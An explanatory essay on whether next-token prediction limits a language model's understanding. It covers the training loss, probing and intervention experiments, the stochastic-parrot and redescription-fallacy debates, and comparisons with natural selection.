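# Whether a next-token prediction objective limits what a model can come to understand

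## What next-token prediction is, and three ways it could limit understanding

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. The procedure isn't specific to grammar, arithmetic or other people's beliefs, yet the resulting models write about all of these, often correctly. Some people conclude that such a model cannot understand what its text is about, because it has only learned to guess the next word. Others reply that guessing well enough requires understanding. Both sides base their arguments largely on the training task, so its details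 matter.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at every step it gives each token a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for". In their simplified case, with only four candidates for the next token, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a separate step draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the passage, and the network runs again. The text a user sees therefore depends on the rule for drawing tokens as well as on the network.

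A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve. For next-token prediction it is the cross-entropy loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. Over T predictions,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the one that really follows. Lower is better. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A correct token with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.125 costs 3 bits, and the average over the two is 2 bits. A token with probability 1 would cost nothing, while the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes are expensive.

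These are the same bits that measure the size of a file. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text, giving short codes to likely sequences and long codes to unlikely ones. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that lowering the loss is equivalent to shortening the compressed text. The compressed size does not include the space needed to store the network, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that scores models by compression, states this explicitly.

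The formula uses only the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one worked out the answer and the other memorised it. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model could learn from prediction include arithmetic ("The square root of 4 is 2"), a fact (a sentence naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*) and a stereotype ("The professor said that he"). Learning any of these lowers the loss in the same way, by raising the probability of the actual next token.

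The training algorithm nevertheless adjusts all the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. It works backwards from the loss and changes each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. During training, the network always receives the real preceding text rather than its own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing.

### Base models and finished products

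Pretraining is training on next-token prediction over a very large body of text, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which limits its usefulness. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a small base model from the Ministral family treating an instruction as a passage to complete. A base model may well respond to a question with several more questions, since lists of questions are common online.

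Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, which still uses the cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning then scores whole responses, instead of comparing each token with one already written, and makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers they can verify as correct, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

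Post-training changes the predictor itself, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The systems people now use have been through both pretraining and post-training. Anthropic, for example, writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining. Conversations with these systems are therefore poor evidence of what next-token prediction alone can or cannot achieve. Base models, and small models that researchers train for the purpose, are much better evidence.

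### Looking inside a network

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activity, and researchers can record them and look for patterns. An internal representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that the network uses to compute its output. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat these as separate conditions, each with its own test.

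In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is plural. To test whether a network represents that fact, researchers first check whether its activity carries the information. They record the activity for many sentences with singular and plural subjects and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries the information. To find out whether the network uses it, they need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number in a 2022 study, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

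The intervention is necessary because a probe can succeed on information that the network does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the results of probing and intervention can differ. It studied BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT is therefore not a next-token predictor, but the same reasoning applies. The researchers trained a probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activity, then deleted the part of the activity that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left.

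One of their probes detected with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase. Deleting that information did not hurt word prediction, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Another probe identified broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of components at random left it at 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. These tests left the target words in BERT's input, which explains the high starting accuracy. With the words hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase-start information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while deleting part-of-speech information lowered it by almost 24.

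Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase information. If so, the probe found information left over from that earlier use. The result covers only one stage of the computation, so it doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

A failed probe is not decisive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, yet replacing that activity changed the models' answers. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the activity had no effect.

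One weakness of interventions is that they can push a network far from its normal state. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can drive the output, but so extreme a setting makes it harder to tell how much the model relies on the pattern in an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

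### A working sense of "understand"

We can answer whether next-token prediction limits understanding only if "understand" has a meaning that both sides can test. Here, a model understands a domain to the extent that it represents the domain's structure and uses that structure correctly in unfamiliar cases. This definition is close to a widespread view in philosophy, which Beckmann and Queloz also adopt, that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect. On that view, someone with this grasp can handle new situations and judge what would have happened if things had been different.

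The definition includes unfamiliar cases because a model could handle many familiar ones with a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers without representing the structure that makes them right. For example, "match the verb to the nearest noun" works for "The keys are on the table" but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun is "cabinet". A high score on sentences like the first would not show whether a model had learned this heuristic or the rule that a verb agrees with its subject.

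In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subject and verb are adjacent. In such text, matching the verb to its subject gives the same result as matching it to the nearest noun, so the loss on agreement could not have favoured the correct rule. The models still chose the right verb in new sentences with many words between subject and verb.

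Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a single model can have more of it in some domains than in others. Beckmann and Queloz find evidence that simple heuristics and more structured mechanisms coexist in a single network. They prefer to ask which mechanism performs a given task rather than whether language models in general understand.

Some philosophers think understanding requires more, such as conscious experience or a connection between words and the things in the world they name. A model could meet the working definition and still not understand in their sense.

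### Three strengths of the claim

"Next-token prediction limits understanding" can mean that no network trained only to predict tokens could ever understand, whatever its size and however much text it receives. Bender and Koller came close to this claim in 2020 when they argued, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that language models are unable to learn meaning because the connection between language and the world is absent from their learning environment. Their complaint is at least as much about training only on text as about the objective, and they deny that models learn linguistic meaning, which is not quite the working sense of understanding above. In that sense, a single network with only this training would refute the impossibility claim if it represented a domain's structure and used it correctly in new cases.

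The claim can also mean that the objective does not guarantee understanding. A network might reach a low loss in some domain by memorising and combining heuristics. One accurate predictor that lacked the relevant structure would prove this claim. It is a much weaker claim, compatible with a great deal of understanding in other networks or domains. If it is true, a low loss is not enough to show that a network understands.

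The claim can also be that the objective favours some kinds of competence over others. Grammar helps with predicting almost every word, and Millière and Buckner think the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a network to track it. Citing Butlin (2021), they are more doubtful that the same objective gives internal states the function of representing things outside language. No single model can confirm or refute this version of the claim. Testing it requires comparing, for example, networks that learn from the same data under different objectives, or skills that affect the loss a great deal with skills that hardly affect it.

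Arguments on both sides confuse these claims. A sceptic shows that a good predictor lacked a coherent picture of its domain and concludes that prediction can never produce one, though the result supports only "no guarantee". A defender finds a genuine representation in one network and concludes that large models in general must understand what they write about, though the finding refutes only "impossible".

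### The perfect score, the trained network and the network in use

Another source of confusion is that arguments about what a perfect predictor would have to contain are about an ideal that nobody has built. A perfect predictor would match the true probabilities in every context, which would give it the lowest possible loss on any body of text. That loss is above zero because text is never fully predictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase half of all writers continue with "yes" and half with "no". The best possible predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit. A predictor that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, an average of about 1.74.

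Training produces a network of limited size, fitted to a limited amount of text by small adjustments, and its loss stays somewhat above the ideal. Networks that work quite differently inside could reach about the same loss. The definition of the objective does not determine which of them training tends to produce, so experiments are needed to find out.

A network's performance also depends on how it is used. It may receive prompts unlike anything in its training text, it continues from its own earlier output, and a product may give it search and other tools. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which the same GPT-4 model was 32.6% to 49.0% more accurate when the prompt included retrieved material. A chatbot's wrong answer may come from the objective, the particular network that training produced, post-training, or how the product supplies information to the model, and a transcript of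 the conversation will rarely be enough to tell which.

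## The argument that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens

People who think the training objective rules out understanding often reason like this:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict tokens.
2. Training a system only to do X produces a system that does only X.
3. Predicting tokens is not understanding.
4. Therefore the model does not understand.

The view is common enough that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to rebut it. According to the paper, the view's proponents hold that such a simple objective rules out anything as complex as cognition.

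The first premise is true of base models but false of most products built on them. The third doesn't rule out understanding if it means only that predicting and understanding are different things, because a system could do both. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, in which "does only X" is ambiguous. It may describe the model's output. Whether a language model is translating a sentence or adding two numbers, it outputs only a probability for each possible next token. But we can't infer from this how the network computes those probabilities, just as we can't infer how students work out their answers in a written exam from the fact that they only put marks on paper.

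The phrase may also mean that the network has no internal representation of anything that isn't part of the objective, such as grammar or geography. That reading would support the conclusion. But the objective scores only the probabilities the network outputs, so it doesn't settle what a trained network represents internally.

### Shanahan on knowing and predicting

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a careful version of the argument. In his view, when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of publicly available text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer when the prompt is "Twinkle twinkle". The model does the same thing whether it is stating a fact or finishing a line of a rhyme.

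His argument is about what he calls the bare-bones model, the network that outputs probabilities, rather than the chatbot built around it. He writes that this model doesn't "really" know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to speak of knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because the words don't state a fact.

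The example shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a system with the first must lack the second, and Shanahan does not rest his case on it. He considers the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms worth calling knowledge, if they are the best way to predict tokens. He answers that a bare-bones model, whatever its mechanisms, cannot check its words against external reality or any other outside standard of truth, such as agreement with other speakers. He thinks we cannot say that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense unless it can tell truth from falsehood.

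This argument doesn't depend on next-token prediction, because a network trained on the same text with another objective would be just as unable to look at Rwanda. Shanahan accepts that a model encodes knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and perhaps everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains. But the comparison leaves out an ability that matters under the working definition of understanding. A network might be able to apply what it encodes about Burundi to a question nobody foresaw, which an encyclopedia cannot do, and experiments can test whether it does.

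Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, later rejected the reading that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He says he was claiming only that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a language model, even where we would use it for a person who produced the same sentence. He wishes he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He also thinks less caution is needed as systems gradually gain more ways of finding things out. A simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a particular pot is full of water. A robot with a camera is closer to the situations in which people learned to talk about belief.

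### The stochastic parrot

The other well-known version comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which warns that people tend "to impute meaning where there is none" and that this can mislead both researchers and the public about synthetic text. In her slides on the subject, Bender defines a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Two people in conversation both contribute to a shared model of the world, but Bender holds that when one party is a language model, only the human reader makes sense of the text, and its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

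If she is right, fluent text is poor evidence of understanding, because readers will find sense in it whether or not the system understands it. This argument also depends little on the training objective, since the slides attribute the lack of meaning to training on linguistic form alone, as Bender and Koller did in 2020.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, explicitly separate the charge that language models only predict tokens from the charge that they are parrots. A mechanism that predicts words might, at least in principle, use their meanings, while real parrots mimic sounds and predict nothing. Someone can also accept one description and reject the other. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a generative model of the statistical distribution of tokens, and later says that contemporary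 ones are "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

The charges therefore need different replies. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen argue a model's words could refer to things through the same historical chain of use that links human speakers' words to them. If so, "Burundi" in a model's output could refer to Burundi even if the model only predicts tokens. That would answer the parrot charge but not the claim about prediction. Conversely, even if a network used an internal map of central Africa to choose its words, a critic could still deny that the words mean anything.

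### The redescription fallacy

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls the step from "it predicts tokens" to "it cannot understand" the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that a system lacks a capacity because its workings can also be described in simpler terms. The paper points out that a piano produces harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that nobody concludes brain activity cannot implement thought because it is a collection of neural firings. Describing what a language model does as "next-token predictions", "statistical calculations" or "linear algebra" may likewise be accurate without settling what those operations amount to when organised in a particular way.

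They add that an argument of this form can still succeed if it comes with evidence that a system so described inherently cannot have the capacity in question. For example, their 2026 survey mentions results from complexity theory that set provable bounds on what transformers, the dominant network design, can compute under various constraints. But these results are about the architecture, and each needs a proof, which the phrase "only predicts tokens" does not provide.

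In 2026 Millière and Buckner restated the fallacy as the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining minimises next-token prediction error. They find two mistakes in this. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other functions, and it treats the training objective as a full account of what the trained model does. The first objection applies only to models that have had post-training, but the second also applies to base models and directly addresses the premise that training for X yields only X. A model trained only to predict text may, for example, learn to solve mathematical problems or translate between languages.

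*Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) develops this reply and deliberately leaves out fine-tuning, because models seem to learn most of their capabilities in pretraining. It considers the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is", which on Shanahan's account is only a request for a likely word. Language models can group the words of such a prompt into phrases, so that "of the Netherlands" specifies which capital city is meant. They also probably have related internal patterns for "the Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". Nobody explicitly trained them to do either; both emerged as the models got better at predicting words. The paper describes the objective as predicting masked words, which is BERT's task, but applies the reply to GPT-3 and GPT-4 too. It acknowledges that models may not process this particular prompt in exactly this way, and its argument does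 not require them to "really" understand the prompt.

Exposing the fallacy does not show that language models understand anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every input in a giant database of possible exchanges. "It only looks up strings" fully describes how Blockhead works. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models are not literally like this, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more moderate sceptic can still suspect that they do well only on cases similar to their training examples. Researchers can address that suspicion by studying trained networks, but not by analysing the wording of the objective.

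### Play-Doh, WD-40 and changes of function

Grzankowski and colleagues begin their own case by asking why a reductive account of a language model should stop at saying that it predicts tokens. Inside there is only arithmetic on arrays of numbers, so perhaps it is just a number cruncher. Hardly anyone says this. Grzankowski and colleagues think that is because training adjusted the arithmetic for the sake of predicting tokens, which made prediction the model's function, but a thing's function can change later.

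On one view, a new use changes a thing's function only once the thing is redesigned for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and redesigned it for play, adding colours and moulds, so its function changed. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has apparently not altered the basic product to make it lubricate better, so on this view it is still just a water displacer. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to redesign a language model to answer questions and give advice, so its function has changed too, as Play-Doh's did.

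This gives a good reason to stop calling a finished chatbot a mere predictor, especially if it was trained with reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on instructions still scores the model on the next token. People can get a base model to translate or summarise by writing a suitable prompt, but nobody has modified it for those purposes. By the argument's own test, then, a base model resembles WD-40 and is still "just a next-token predictor". The argument corrects the premise about how developers train models, but it doesn't challenge the link between what a system was optimised for and what it is.

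Their example is a stronger objection to the sceptic than the argument they build on it. As they say, WD-40 is good at lubricating, although its makers optimised it for something else. If "does only X" is a claim about what a thing can do, WD-40 is a counterexample. If it is a claim about what a thing is for, it may be true of base models, but a model whose sole function is to predict tokens could still understand chemistry.

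### What "it predicts tokens" fails to explain

The same paper's second argument does apply to base models. Imagine two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Both models predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain the difference. The explanation has to mention what each model has learned about how the tokens in its domain relate to one another.

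Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just a predictor" view to the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. They suspect its appeal comes from the idea that explaining how something is put together explains everything about it. But genes have to work together in a genome, and some genetic elements spread by making many copies of themselves, which can disrupt the genome. To understand such a case, a biologist has to consider selection on both the element and the genome. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting one token at a time, but describing this method leaves out the structure that makes the paragraph a sensible answer.

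A sceptic can accept most of this. One model was trained on text about baseball and the other on text about baking, and the statistics of the two collections may be the whole of the missing explanation. The paper claims only that a model has learned syntactic and "(possibly)" semantic structure. Its argument shows that "it predicts tokens" doesn't fully explain any particular success. The fuller explanation might involve an internal representation of the domain, or a large stock of word associations.

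### What a state was selected to track

A more demanding way to connect the objective with what a network represents starts from a problem about error. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers solve this by appealing to function. The state represents flies if a process of selection favoured it for tracking flies, and its response to a bee is then a mistake. On this account, an internal pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the pattern has the right history of selection.

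*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests that the stochastic parrot argument can be read this way. The argument would be that a state represents what it was selected to track, and pretraining selects for predicting the next word, so a model's internal states have the function of tracking words and none of them represents the world. This version is better than the bare claim that training for X yields only X, because it gives a reason why training history should matter. Even when a probe and an intervention both succeed, they don't refute it, because neither test establishes what a state is for. Butlin's doubt about next-token prediction is of this kind, and Millière and Buckner share it, at least at first sight.

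Goldstein and Levinstein concede that in pretraining there is "no direct pressure to represent the world nor to represent truth". They reply that the pressure can be indirect, since representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. A model that has to predict the text of a physics textbook, for example, would benefit from some grasp of physics. If training kept a pattern of activity because it improved predictions by tracking a physical quantity, then tracking that quantity is part of the pattern's function. They explain biological representation in the same way. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those states helped them hunt flies.

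The reply shows that an objective defined over words can select for states that track other things. It doesn't show that this happened in a given network, because a model might also predict the textbook from familiar phrases. Also, if many writers repeat the same mistake about falling bodies, the model with the lowest loss on their text will predict the mistake. A state that training kept because it helped prediction might therefore have the function of tracking what people write about falling bodies, rather than how bodies fall. In a good textbook the two coincide, so predicting the textbook well doesn't show which one the state has the function of tracking.

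One reply to this appeals to post-training. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences selects states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, which would give those states the function of representing the world. Like the Play-Doh argument, this gives little support to the claim that base models represent the world, although Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining alone might produce such states in constrained domains such as board games. The sceptic's argument also depends on the contested theory that past selection determines what a state represents. Buckner, for example, has proposed that this depends instead on what the system's own error correction is disposed to make the state indicate better in future.

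The sceptic can replace the premise that training for X yields only X with a weaker one that is much easier to defend: training for X guarantees no more than X requires. This supports the claim that the next-token objective does not guarantee an understanding of chemistry, for example. To conclude that a particular model does not understand chemistry, the sceptic would also need evidence about that model.

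## Natural selection as a comparison: a simple criterion and rich capacities

Natural selection is the usual counterexample to the premise that training for X yields only X. Its only criterion is whether a heritable trait leads its bearers to leave more surviving offspring. Yet it produced animals that see, fly and plan, and one species that does mathematics, so a simple criterion can produce more than simple capacities.

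Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, uses the comparison to answer the stochastic parrot charge. Like Millière and Buckner, he separates the training objective from what the trained model does. He points out that the best ways of maximising fitness turned out to include seeing, flying and even having models of the world, which a critic of evolution would miss by saying that organisms only maximise fitness.

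Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, applies the point to a person working on a maths problem. Reproductive success shaped her brain, but she isn't thinking about sex, or about how good grades might lead to a job and then to children. Alexander accepts that people are "just survival-and-reproduction machines" in one sense, since we have our faculties because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Even this is probably too strong, as some traits are by-products of others. But it doesn't follow that the person working on the problem isn't really thinking.

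*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) calls this the indirect acquisition of skills and gives examples from engineering as well as biology. Groups of robots that researchers selected only for foraging developed a way of communicating. A robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube also learned to rotate and shift objects. These cases show that the pattern doesn't require biology or billions of years. They are easier cases than language models, though, because handling a cube is an obvious part of solving it.

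The comparison therefore shows that we cannot infer a simple capacity from a simple criterion. Evolution and AI training need very little in common for this conclusion to hold, because the premise it refutes is about simple criteria in general. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that training a network to predict tokens yields a mere predictor, and animal evolution is not a counterexample to that claim. But the sceptic then needs a reason specific to networks or text, because the simplicity of the objective is not enough.

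### What selection favours and what organisms do

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides write that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). An adaptation is a trait that selection kept because it helped ancestors reproduce, and organisms go on using it whether or not it still helps. Our sense of taste is adapted to an environment in which calories were scarce. If it worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. People eat ice cream because they have a taste for sugar, which selection favoured because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

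Selection can also leave much for the organism to work out. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander says that evolution gave him hunger, but he figured out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

The same distinction applies to a language model. The loss explains why training kept a mechanism, but the mechanism need not resemble a guess based on word frequencies. Alexander cites research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. It is measuring length rather than recalling which tokens usually come before a line break. This finding doesn't show that Claude understands what the text is about.

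The comparison fits a network's internal workings better than its output. A monk can use a brain that selection shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy, but a base model cannot give up predicting tokens, because predictions are its only output.

### What the comparison leaves open

Chalmers is cautious in extending the comparison from animals to language models, saying it "may well turn out" that the best way to minimise prediction error includes using world models, which are internal representations of a domain's states and how they change. He says that whether existing models have them is an empirical question. In 2023 he thought there was at least some evidence that they did, but that their world models often seemed fragile.

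Nolfi also thinks the step needs more support. He argues that training is less likely to produce a skill the more indirectly that skill is connected to the task being rewarded. He suggests that language models overcome this partly because they have a huge amount of text to learn from, and partly because written language is more predictable than a robot's physical interactions, in which small differences can grow into large ones. He also thinks prediction error is a very reliable measure of a model's knowledge and skills, so that any improvement in skill lowers the error and vice versa. This is doubtful, because a network can also lower its error by memorising. All three factors concern text and networks, so evolution is not evidence for them.

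Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, draw a different lesson from evolution. They group brains and artificial networks together as "direct-fit" models and argue that both, like natural selection, arrive at solutions through a long series of blind adjustments. One of their main examples is GPT-2, a language model with over 1.5 billion parameters that learned from more than 8 million documents. They argue that direct fitting can work well in new cases "without explicitly modeling the underlying generative structure of the world".

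Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around a parabola. A model that has found the parabola's formula can predict points far outside the range of its data. A flexible curve fitted to the same points predicts well between them but fails beyond them. If the data are dense and varied enough, though, almost every new case lies between old ones, and the flexible curve predicts well enough. They also describe a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. It scored 95–99% on common tests and could handle people who were not in its training data. They expect it would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

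On this account, a language model might do well because its training text covers so much, rather than because it has learned how things behave. Hasson and colleagues also say such models may implicitly learn some grammatical structure, so direct fitting doesn't rule out internal representations. But both they and Chalmers can appeal to natural selection, so the comparison doesn't settle which of them is right about a given network. Tests on cases unlike the training data would be more informative.

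### Bacteria

Natural selection produced people, but it also produced bacteria, which reproduce very successfully without understanding anything. A simple criterion can therefore produce rich capacities but doesn't have to. So the fact that evolution produced minds doesn't show that the next-token objective guarantees understanding in language models. This supports a limited scepticism, but not the stronger claim that the objective prevents understanding.

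Even when selection produces a nervous system, its abilities can be narrow. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, imagines one nervous system that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake but no other snake, and another that recognises what snakes have in common. If an animal's ancestors met only rattlesnakes, selection might have done little to favour the more general system.

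A defender of language models can reply that bacteria don't need understanding to live as they do, while some text is hard to predict without it. That may be true, but the claim about text needs its own argument.

### A world that responds

An animal's actions affect what happens to it next. If it misjudges a jump, it falls. If hares become faster, slow foxes go hungry, so selection favours faster foxes, which are harder for hares to escape. A fixed collection of text doesn't change in response to the network that learns from it. The network is corrected at every token, but it cannot try something out to see what happens, and its corrections come from what people wrote rather than from the things they wrote about. Hasson and colleagues point out that GPT-2 also lacked the visual and social cues that people have when they learn language.

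Nolfi also suggests that evolution can keep producing new abilities without apparent limit, whereas a model trained on human text may acquire only the kinds of ability that its human writers had. He contrasts such models with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and so was not restricted to human solutions. He allows that a language model could outperform people at abilities they already have.

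This difference makes evolution a weaker precedent for what text alone can teach. It doesn't make the sceptic's inference valid, because the sceptic argued from the simplicity of the objective, not from the lack of a responsive world. It also doesn't show that language models cannot understand, since a model limited by human abilities could still understand a great deal.

### Directed and undirected change

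Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a network, calculates each change from the loss. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and selection then favours some of them. The two searches are therefore very different, but the sceptic's premise is about the criterion, not how the search works.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the "just a predictor" view to the gene's-eye view, and they argue that evolution and reinforcement learning have a deep formal connection. In their simple model, a learner picks responses at random, and each success makes the successful response more likely. The model also describes selection if we treat the probabilities as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness. Pretraining works differently because it doesn't involve trying out responses and waiting for a reward.

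In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points to a looser similarity: gradient descent and natural selection are both "locally-greedy", meaning they favour changes that bring an immediate improvement. A directed search may find a good general solution sooner, but it may also find a shortcut sooner, so the difference in direction is not much of an argument for either side.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or a lifetime?

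A more serious problem with the comparison is that the genome contains very little of what an adult knows. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. He concedes that we cannot easily convert connections into stored information, but still concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. Selection produced brains that can learn algebra but are not born knowing it, whereas pretraining stores what a model knows directly in its weights.

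Alexander acknowledges this problem and calls his analogy "slightly off". He says evolution shaped the brain's learning algorithms, which in turn shape the connections between neurons. He thinks the most powerful of these algorithms is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself to predict better. Evolution therefore corresponds to AI companies designing systems for profit, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to next-token training. He uses the evolution comparison anyway because he thinks it may be easier to teach.

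Byrnes makes a similar comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the programmers' code, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution. He is arguing against a forecast that an automated search will design a human-level AI from scratch, in a way its programmers don't understand. He does not deny that simple objectives can produce rich capacities, and he describes GPT-3 as a simple learning algorithm with "a ridiculously simple objective" and considers it great evidence that such algorithms can learn a common-sense model of the world.

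Buckman matches the stages differently. He compares pretraining to evolution because both slowly compress a vast amount of past experience, one into a network's weights and the other into DNA. He compares using the trained model to learning within a lifetime. This comparison also has some merit, since a pretrained model can pick up a new task from its prompt without changing its weights.

None of this restores the sceptic's inference, because even an inherited ability to learn algebra is much richer than the criterion that produced it. But these points weaken evolution as a precedent for training that puts knowledge directly into a system. Learning within a lifetime is a closer match, but it isn't clearly driven by a single simple criterion. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that people learn from rewards as well as from errors in predicting what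 they will sense. They also start with learning algorithms that evolution has already shaped. A child learning to understand addition is therefore weak evidence that prediction alone can produce understanding.

Pope mainly argues against the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, death then erases what the animal learned, and selection changes the genome only slightly before the next generation starts again. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Developers don't repeatedly erase what an AI system has learned during training, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

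He also argues that examples like the taste for sugar are a poor guide to how a trained network will handle unfamiliar prompts. Each person today learns afresh in the world they are born into, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one.

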